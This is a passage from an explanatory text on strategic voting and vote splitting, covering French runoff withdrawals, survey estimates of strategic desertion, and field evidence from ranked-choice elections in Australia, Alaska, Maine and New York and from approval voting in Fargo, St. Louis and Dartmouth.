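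The study does not measure what share of a third candidate's supporters refuse to abandon their favourite for one of the top two. Supporters who do abandon their favourite vote for one of the top two whether or not the third candidate runs, so they aren't counted among the voters whose choice changes. Pons and Tricaud explain their results with a mixture of voters who always back their favourite, voters who compromise without taking the first group into account, and voters who do take it into account.

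### Withdrawals between rounds

French parties can avoid splitting the vote by withdrawing a candidate before the second round. In Pons and Tricaud's data, third-place candidates who qualified for the second round withdrew about half the time. Left-wing parties commonly ask a candidate to stand down if another left-wing candidate finished higher. Granzier, Pons and Tricaud (2019), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, found that even a narrow lead in the first round makes a candidate more likely to stay in and win. Allied parties use the first-round ranking to decide who should withdraw. Voters use it to decide whom to unite behind, and some also like to vote for a winner.

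Many more candidates withdrew in the 2024 parliamentary election. First-round turnout was about 67%, so a candidate could reach the 12.5% threshold with roughly 19% of the vote, and more than 300 constituencies had at least three qualifiers. Over 200 candidates then withdrew to avoid splitting the vote against the far-right National Rally, leaving about 90 contests with three or more candidates. Most of those who withdrew were from the left-wing alliance or President Macron's centrist bloc. The National Rally and its allies led the first round with a third of the vote but finished third in seats.

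It is uncertain how many seats the withdrawals changed. Some voters would have abandoned a trailing candidate anyway, but the French results near the threshold suggest that many would not have. Under plurality, the same parties would have had to choose joint candidates before anyone voted, based on polls and past results.

### What surveys find

Ballot totals do not show who voted against their own preference, so researchers also survey voters. In a typical survey, respondents rate each candidate and then report their vote. If someone rates A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0 but votes for B, researchers count the vote as strategic if B had a better chance than A. In a two-round election, having a chance can mean being in contention for second place.

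People also desert a favourite for reasons other than strategy. Blais and Gschwend (2010) treat desertion of a preferred party as mostly strategic, except when the voter was drawn to another party's leader. They add that a vote for one's favourite can also be strategic, if the voter chose that party partly because it had a chance. Surveys of desertion therefore leave out some voters who consider the polls.

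Pons and Tricaud cite survey estimates that 3% to 17% of voters in Canadian and British plurality elections vote strategically. Respondents may raise their rating of the candidate they ended up voting for, which hides strategic votes, or falsely report having voted for the winner, which can make sincere votes look strategic. The rates also look low because most people's favourite is already a contender, so they have no reason to vote for someone else. In German elections, each voter casts one vote for a party list under proportional rules and another for a local candidate under plurality. The economist Jörg Spenkuch compared the two and estimated that about a third of voters behave strategically.

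*Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (Aguirre Fernández 2025) compared the two rules using surveys from presidential elections. A 2023 version, covering 74,063 respondents and 51 elections in 20 countries, found no less strategic desertion in the first round of two-round elections than under plurality, and if anything more. This contradicts an argument supporters of two-round voting often make, that it lets people vote sincerely in the first round and leave strategy for the second. The result agrees with the Brazilian survey by Plutowski and colleagues and with the laboratory elections of Bouton and colleagues. The laboratory elections also showed no significant difference between the two rules in who won or in voters' welfare.

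This and Fujiwara's result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose 10% of voters in a plurality election favour a hopeless candidate and half of them desert. If two-round voting attracts more candidates, as in Italy, 25% might favour a hopeless one and a fifth of them might desert. In both elections 5% of all voters desert, but each supporter of a hopeless candidate is much more likely to do so under plurality. Voters can also desert a fifth-placed candidate for a third-placed one who might reach the second round, which doesn't add to the top two candidates' votes.

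Countries choose their electoral rules, and those that elect presidents by plurality may differ from the others in their parties and voters, which weakens the worldwide comparison. The Brazilian comparison avoids this problem, so Fujiwara's design is better evidence that the rule itself changes behaviour, at least in cities of about 200,000 voters. The surveys are more useful for showing that strategic desertion persists in national politics under two-round voting.

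Plutowski and colleagues point out that in two-round elections, even supporters of a leading candidate may switch if that candidate polls badly. Plaza's *Voting When You Already Know the Results* examines Peru's 2026 presidential election, in which a logistical failure left some people voting after early results were out. Plaza argues that such voters move to the strongest candidate in their own political camp, who is not always the national front-runner.

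### The second choices these ballots leave out

Voters in these studies could name only one candidate at a time, so the results do not show how they would use a ranked or approval ballot. In the invented French constituency, ranked-choice voting would eliminate F and elect R by 29 to 26 if all six switchers ranked R second. Under approval voting, R would win if at least four of the six approved both F and R and everyone else approved only one candidate.

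The French data show that switchers will vote for their second choice when their favourite is absent, but not whether they would also approve or rank that candidate while their favourite was still running. The seven loyal voters, who choose neither R nor L when F is absent, have even less reason to mark a second candidate. Parties would also have to decide again whether to run F, and none of the three natural experiments shows what they would do if voters could mark both F and R.

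## Field evidence from places that adopted ranked-choice or approval voting

Australians have ranked candidates for their House of Representatives since 1918, and a growing number of American states and cities have adopted ranked-choice voting in the past two decades. Ballots from these elections show how many candidates people mark when they can mark more than one, and the campaigns show how parties respond. There are far fewer results to study from approval voting.

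Much of the American evidence comes from Alaska, which publishes anonymous records of how each voter ranked the candidates. FairVote produced many of the analyses of those records. Its counts are useful, but its conclusions about how well ranked-choice voting works need more caution because it campaigns for the method.

### How far down the ballot voters go

Australian federal House elections require voters to number every candidate, so no valid ballot runs out of choices, but a voter who stops early casts an invalid ballot. About 5% of House ballots were invalid in 2022, including those left blank.

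American voters can rank as few candidates as they like. FairVote's *Analysis from Alaska's RCV elections in November 2022* reports that voters used an average of 2.1 rankings in races with four candidates and 1.7 in races with three. Supporters of front-runners rank fewer candidates than other voters do. In Alaska's 2026 race for governor, one Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, faced three Republicans. Huang found a second choice on more than 67% of the ballots that ranked a Republican first, but on only 25% of those that ranked Kreiss-Tomkins first. His supporters lost nothing by ranking only him, because he was never eliminated and their second choices would not have been counted.

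Ranking only a few candidates matters more when all of them are eliminated, because the ballot then drops out of the count. The table shows how many ballots had dropped out by the final round of four elections.

| Election | Candidates | Exhausted ballots | Share of ballots | Winner's final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2nd congressional district, 2018 | 4 | 8,253 | 2.8% | 3,509 |
| New York City, Democratic primary for mayor, 2021 | 13 | 140,202 | 14.9% | 7,197 |
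| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | 3 | 11,262 | 6.0% | 5,233 |
| Alaska, US Senate, November 2022 | 4 | 9,086 | 3.5% | 18,673 |

In the first three, exhausted ballots outnumbered the votes separating the finalists. The loser in Maine would have needed over 71% of the exhausted ballots to win, which is a lot to expect from supporters of two minor candidates. In New York, Kathryn Garcia would have needed less than 53% to overtake Eric Adams. New Yorkers could rank only five of the 13 candidates, so some may have had a preference between Adams and Garcia but no space left to rank either. Others may not have cared which of the two won.

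### When the first-round leader lost

In Maine's 2018 election, transfers changed who came first. The Republican incumbent, Bruce Poliquin, led the Democrat Jared Golden by 2,171 first choices, and two independents had 23,427 between them. The independents' ballots added 10,427 votes to Golden's total and 4,747 to Poliquin's, and Golden won. Under plurality, Poliquin would have won with the same first choices, though Golden could have won if enough of the independents' supporters had voted for him instead.

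Such reversals are uncommon. In New York's 2021 elections, the candidate with the most first choices won all but three of 63 races, according to PolitiFact. Alaska had 59 state legislative races in November 2022. FairVote's *Alaska's ranked choice voting winners earn strong mandates* counts ten that went to transfers and names three in which the winner came from behind. Alaska had no reversals in 2024. The conservative site Must Read Alaska, in *Not a single race in Alaska was changed due to ranked-choice voting*, reported that the leaders of nine legislative races kept their leads when officials counted the transfers, as did Nick Begich in the US House race.

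The New York and 2022 Alaska figures are both about 5%, close to the 6.9% that Calia and colleagues found when they recounted political elections. First-choice leaders lose more often in Australia, where 16 of the 151 House winners in 2022 had trailed on first choices. Few Australian seats had a first-round majority that year, so transfers could change the result in more of them.

All these figures are based on the candidates who actually ran and the first choices voters marked. A candidate who led on first choices and won after transfers might have lost under plurality if the trailing parties had agreed on one candidate.

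### Signs of compromising

Ballot records do not show whether a voter's first choice was their true favourite. Two Alaskan elections in November 2022 offer indirect, conflicting evidence.

In the August special election, Sarah Palin's supporters helped elect Mary Peltola, although about 2,600 of them could have elected Begich by ranking him first. That gave them an unusually clear reason to compromise when the same three candidates met again in November. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ranked Choice Voting Lifts Unexpected Hopeful in Alaska Election* (2022) gives the August first choices as 31.2% for Palin and 28.5% for Begich. In November they had 25.7% and 23.3%, so Palin's share of their combined vote was 52% both times. If some of her supporters moved to Begich, an equal number of other voters must have moved the opposite way or changed whether they voted. Peltola, by then the incumbent, rose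 from 40.2% to 48.8% and won again.

The Senate race on the same day looks more like compromising. Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican, and Kelly Tshibaka, whom Donald Trump had endorsed, each got about 43%, with Murkowski narrowly ahead. The Democrat, Pat Chesbro, got 10.7%. Elections Daily says Democratic and unaffiliated voters united behind Murkowski from the start. Nearly half of voters ranked a Democrat first for the House that day, so many of them must have ranked a Republican first for the Senate.

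These voters had a strategic reason to rank Murkowski first, because doing so protected her from a centre squeeze. If 17% of the electorate had moved from Murkowski to Chesbro, Murkowski would have fallen to third and been eliminated, leaving Chesbro to face Tshibaka. But some may simply have liked her best. She had been in the Senate for twenty years, and she and Peltola publicly supported each other across party lines.

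### Cards, endorsements and withdrawals

At polling places, Australian parties hand out how-to-vote cards that suggest a ranking of every candidate. A party whose candidate is likely to come third can use its card to influence which rival wins. In 2010 the Liberal Party's card for the seat of Melbourne ranked Adam Bandt, a Green, above his Labor opponent. Bandt trailed Labor by 36% to 38% on first choices but won with 56% after transfers. In 2013 the Liberal card ranked Labor above him.

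| Melbourne | Bandt's first choices | Liberal card favoured | Share of transfers to Bandt | Bandt's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 36% | Greens | 77% | 56% |
| 2013 | 43% | Labor | 41% | 55% |

The card may not explain the whole change, since the transfers include ballots from minor parties and Bandt was better known by 2013. It probably explains much of it, because Liberal voters had no obvious reason to reverse their opinion of the Greens in three years. Voters can ignore a card, but the rules require them to rank even the candidates they dislike, and many have little interest in how they order those candidates.

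Where Australian voters do not have to rank every candidate, a party can have reason to discourage ranking altogether. Queensland had this rule in 2001, when Labor faced several competing conservative parties and campaigned with the slogan "Just Vote 1". Under ranked-choice voting, Labor's own supporters gained nothing by leaving off a second choice. But Labor could gain if conservative voters followed the slogan, because their ballots would drop out of the count when their candidate was eliminated instead of moving to another conservative. Labor won 49% of first choices, so the slogan probably did not decide who governed.

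In New York's 2025 Democratic primary for mayor, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander cooperated against the former governor Andrew Cuomo by each asking their supporters to rank the other second. Under plurality voting, a candidate who praises a rival may lose votes to that rival, but a second-choice endorsement could not hurt Mamdani or Lander as long as their supporters still ranked them first. Mamdani led Cuomo by about 44% to 36% on first choices, with Lander third on 11%, and won the final round by 56% to 44%. Since Mamdani already led on first choices, transfers did not change who won. The endorsements may have raised his first-choice vote by making him look more acceptable, but this cannot be determined from the ballots.

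New York elects its mayor by plurality in November, so vote splitting became a concern again. Cuomo ran this time as an independent, and some of Mamdani's opponents urged the Republican, Curtis Sliwa, to withdraw. Sliwa refused. Mamdani won just over half the vote, so a withdrawal would not have changed the result unless it had also led some of his supporters to vote differently.

Two Alaskan Republicans withdrew from the 2024 House race after the open primary, rather than rely on transfers to hold the party's vote together. In August 2022, 29% of Begich's ballots had gone to Peltola, a Democrat, and another 21% had no further choice. Before the 2024 primary, Begich promised to leave the race if he finished behind Nancy Dahlstrom, the lieutenant governor. He finished ahead of her, and she withdrew, as did the Republican who finished fourth. Lower-placed primary candidates took their places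 on the November ballot, including Eric Hafner, a Democrat then in a federal prison in New York. The Alaska Democratic Party sued to remove him and lost.

Begich led Peltola 48% to 46% in November 2024, and Sorrell reports in *Begich, Bjorkman, Vance Declared Winners After RCV Tabulation* that he passed the 50% threshold after three rounds. Dahlstrom's withdrawal had in effect turned the open primary into a Republican one. The ballots don't show whether Begich would have lost if she had stayed in the race, but both parties clearly thought an extra candidate on their own side was a risk, even with ranked ballots.

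Parties and campaigns still sometimes press lower-placed candidates to leave the general election in favor of better-known ones, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026).

### Alaska in November 2026

The Senate ballot listed two Dan Sullivans and raised the opposite problem, with one side accusing the other of adding a candidate. The dispute did not matter to who won in the certified result. According to Gooding, Peltola had 144,486 votes, Senator Dan Sullivan had 131,965, and Daniel J. Sullivan, a retired teacher, had 4,765. The count ended because Peltola had a majority of first choices. If no one had won a majority, officials would have kept eliminating candidates until two remained (Alaska Division of Elections, 2022).

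FairVote used the ballot records to calculate that Peltola would have beaten the senator by 52.1% to 47.9% after those further rounds. Hutchinson (2026), in *Did the "second Dan Sullivan" affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, found that 34% of the teacher's supporters ranked Peltola above the senator, 23% ranked the senator above Peltola, and 43% ranked neither. Applied to the certified total, those shares would have given Peltola about 500 more votes than the senator, which suggests that the teacher did not draw more votes from the senator than from Peltola.

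Hutchinson concludes that these voters chose the teacher on purpose. The evidence is fairly good for those who also ranked a finalist. Among those who preferred Peltola to the senator, 73% ranked the Democrat first for governor, and among those who preferred the senator, 75% ranked a Republican first. The evidence is weaker for the 43% who didn't rank a finalist, because someone who marked the wrong Sullivan by mistake would think they had already voted for the right one and have no reason to rank him too. The Justice Department wanted to investigate such mistakes but gave up after officials had mixed the counted ballots together.

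The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reports that the senator accepted the certified result on 24 November. State and federal investigations into how the teacher came to run were still open then. The teacher, Peltola and the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee deny the allegations.

Plurality offers no protection against a candidate like the teacher, and American campaigns take advantage of this. According to an Axios count cited by Hutchinson, groups aligned with the two major parties spent more than $16.5 million in 2026 promoting independent and third-party candidates in more than 40 congressional races.

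The governor's race tested whether several Republicans could run without splitting their party's vote. Republican leaders urged voters to "rank the red", and two of the candidates, Treg Taylor and Dave Bronson, asked people to rank all three Republicans. Alaska News' *Ranked choices would put Kreiss-Tomkins over 50% as counting continues* (2026) reported that in an early partial count, the three Republicans together had 50.7% of first choices and Kreiss-Tomkins had 49%, but transfers would still have elected him. About a third of Taylor's ballots ranked nobody else, and another 5% would have moved to Kreiss-Tomkins.

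Later ballots gave Kreiss-Tomkins a majority of first choices. Bickerton (2026), in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*, reports that he had 50.8% when the Associated Press called the race, against 28.1% for Bernadette Wilson, 13.6% for Bronson and 7.7% for Taylor. The three Republicans together had less than half, so the split in the Republican vote, for which Trump had blamed Bronson and Taylor, did not cost Wilson the election. Huang calculates that Kreiss-Tomkins would have beaten Wilson in a final round by 57.4% to 42.6%. Only about 7% of Bronson's and Taylor's supporters ranked him above her, so most of the rise from his first-choice share comes from Republican ballots that ranked neither finalist.

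The House race did need transfers, because Begich led with only 47.5% of first choices, to 41.7% for Bill Hill, an independent. Hafner was on the ballot again, and 45% of his votes moved to Hill and 6% to Begich. A Libertarian candidate's votes went 34% to Hill and 29% to Begich. Transfers roughly halved Begich's lead, but he still won the final round by 51.35% to 48.65%. Of the voters whose first choice was a minor or write-in candidate, just 57% (more than 17,000 people) ranked anyone else.

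Stone (2026) reports in *Watch Alaska's ranked choice tabulation at 5 p.m. Wednesday* that more than a dozen legislative races also required vote transfers. In one, Republican Doug Massie beat a Republican incumbent, Kevin McCabe, by three votes, and McCabe asked for a recount.

Alaskans voted in the same election to keep the system. Percival reports that in the unofficial count of 13 November, 53.5% had voted against repeal and 46.5% for it, a lead of 18,655 votes and a much wider margin than in 2024. But voters were deciding on more than ranked ballots, because repeal would also have brought back party primaries and ended some rules on disclosing political donations.

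### Ranked ballots or open primaries

Alaska adopted its top-four primary and its ranked general election together in 2020, and people often credit one with the effects of the other. Murkowski's re-election in 2022 is the best-known example. According to Elections Daily, Tshibaka would almost certainly have beaten her in a Republican primary. The open primary let Murkowski reach the general election, where she led on first choices and transfers widened her lead. With the same four candidates and the same first choices, she would have won under plurality too.

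Those first choices might have been different under plurality. Chesbro's supporters would have had to choose between backing their candidate and stopping Tshibaka, and most would presumably have voted for Murkowski. The open primary therefore seems to have mattered much more to Murkowski's survival than the ranked ballot did.

The open primary and the ranked count both played a part in the three 2022 legislative races won by candidates who trailed in first-choice votes. In each, the last candidate eliminated belonged to the winner's party. In District 18, for instance, two Democrats faced one Republican, who led until one Democrat was eliminated and votes transferred to the other. The open primary had allowed both Democrats onto the ballot, and the ranked count kept them from losing the seat by splitting the vote. Party primaries would have advanced only one Democrat, who might have won without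 any transfers.

Alaska's open primary and ranked ballot also work together where one party dominates. In House District 28, one of the state's most conservative areas, all four candidates in the 2022 general election were Republicans. A closed primary would have left the choice among them to Republican primary voters. The open primary moved that choice to the November election, and the ranked ballot kept a candidate from winning with a small plurality.

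Supporters of the system say it has moderated Alaska's legislature, where bipartisan coalitions have recently governed. But a bipartisan coalition had already run the House for several years before 2022. Most registered voters in Alaska belong to neither major party, which may make such coalitions easier there than elsewhere. The 2022 elections also followed a redrawing of legislative districts, so a comparison with 2020 would mix the effects of at least three changes.

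The effect on turnout is similarly hard to isolate. Huang notes that Alaska's turnout in 2026 was a record for a midterm election in the state. That year also had an open governorship, a very close Senate race and a national swing to the Democrats. To estimate the effect of ranked ballots, researchers would need to compare many places that adopted them at different times with similar places that did not. Even then, they would have to account for why places change their rules. Maine voters adopted ranked-choice voting in 2016, six years after Paul LePage won the governorship with less than 38% of the vote. After such an unusual result, the next few elections are likely to be more typical under any voting method.

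### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo adopted approval voting in 2018 for a similar reason. A candidate had won a city commission seat in 2015 with 22% of the vote. The city used approval voting in 2020, 2022 and 2024, but most of the contests filled two commission seats at once, and only one was for mayor. North Dakota banned both approval and ranked-choice voting in April 2025, before Fargo could hold a second mayoral election under approval voting. Governor Doug Burgum had vetoed a similar bill in 2023, but his successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed the new one.

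St. Louis uses approval voting only in its nonpartisan March primary, which picks two finalists for an ordinary two-candidate election in April. Voters therefore have to consider both who might reach the April election and who could win it. Supporters of a strong candidate could even have a reason to approve a weak opponent, as in the push-over strategy.

| Election | Candidates | Approvals per ballot | Minimum share of bullet votes |
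|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 (two seats) | 7 | 2.3 | – |
| Fargo commission, 2022 (two seats) | 15 | 3.1 | – |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1.6 | 40% |
| St. Louis mayor, March 2021 | 4 | 1.6 | 44% |
| St. Louis mayor, March 2025 | 4 | 1.4 | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the unrounded averages. A voter who does not bullet vote approves at least two candidates, so an average of 1.6 means that at least 40% of voters approved just one. The true share is higher if some voters approved three or more. This calculation gives no minimum for the commission elections, because voters there approved more than two candidates on average. They were filling two seats, which gave them an extra reason to mark a second name.

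The totals do not show how many people bullet voted to protect their favourite and how many simply liked only one candidate.

It is hard to find an election in either city that would clearly have had a different winner under another method. In Fargo's mayoral election, the incumbent, Tim Mahoney, beat six rivals with about 65% approval, and he would probably have won under plurality as well. Approval ballots do not rank candidates, so it is impossible to check whether he would have beaten each rival head-to-head.

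The 2021 primary in St. Louis was closer. Tishaura Jones had 57% approval, Cara Spencer 46% and Lewis Reed 39%, and Jones beat Spencer in April by 52% to 48%. Many voters approved two or three candidates in March, so the totals don't show whom they would have chosen if limited to one, and Reed might have reached the final instead of Spencer. The reform's supporters contrast 2021 with the 2017 Democratic primary, which Lyda Krewson won with 32% to Jones's 30% in a crowded field. Krewson did not run in 2021, so the two elections differed in candidates as well as voting method. In 2025, Spencer had 68% approval to Jones's 33% and won the second vote by 64% to 36%. Her lead was so large that the voting method probably didn't change the result.

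### Scholarly societies and Dartmouth

Organisations outside government have used approval voting for longer, mostly in elections with little campaigning. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body with several hundred thousand members, adopted it in the late 1980s and dropped it in 2002. An official said this was because few members were approving more than one candidate. Brams replied that the society would need approval voting more than before, because the society had made it easier for candidates to get onto the ballot.

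Alumni of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire used approval voting to choose some of the college's trustees. Between 2004 and 2007, four candidates who had reached the ballot by petition beat the official nominees, who often ran three to a seat. Supporters of the official nominees could have avoided splitting their vote by approving all of them, but too few did. In 2009 the alumni voted 82% to 18% to stop using approval voting.

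Dartmouth's students adopted approval voting two years later to elect their student body president, and replaced it with plurality voting before the 2017 election. Several winners had the approval of less than 40% of voters. In 2014 and 2016, more than 80% of voters approved only one candidate.

Supporters of approval voting answer that these cases are weak evidence against it. The alumni were fighting over petition candidates and control of the board, and they used the choice of voting method to gain an advantage. A student who knows only one candidate has no reason to approve another. And if every voter approves only one candidate, approval voting gives the same result as plurality, so a place that adopts it should not do worse than before.

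That last argument is sound for a fixed set of candidates and ballots, but it leaves a serious problem. Approval voting's main promise is that similar candidates can run without splitting their vote, and this fails if their supporters do not approve both. In the Dartmouth trustees' elections, relying on that promise seems to have hurt the side that ran several candidates. High rates of bullet voting also affect voters' influence differently from the short ballots in Alaska. Three-quarters of Kreiss-Tomkins's supporters ranked nobody else, but they lost no influence because he was never eliminated. An approval voter who marks only a favourite with no chance of winning has no say between the leaders.
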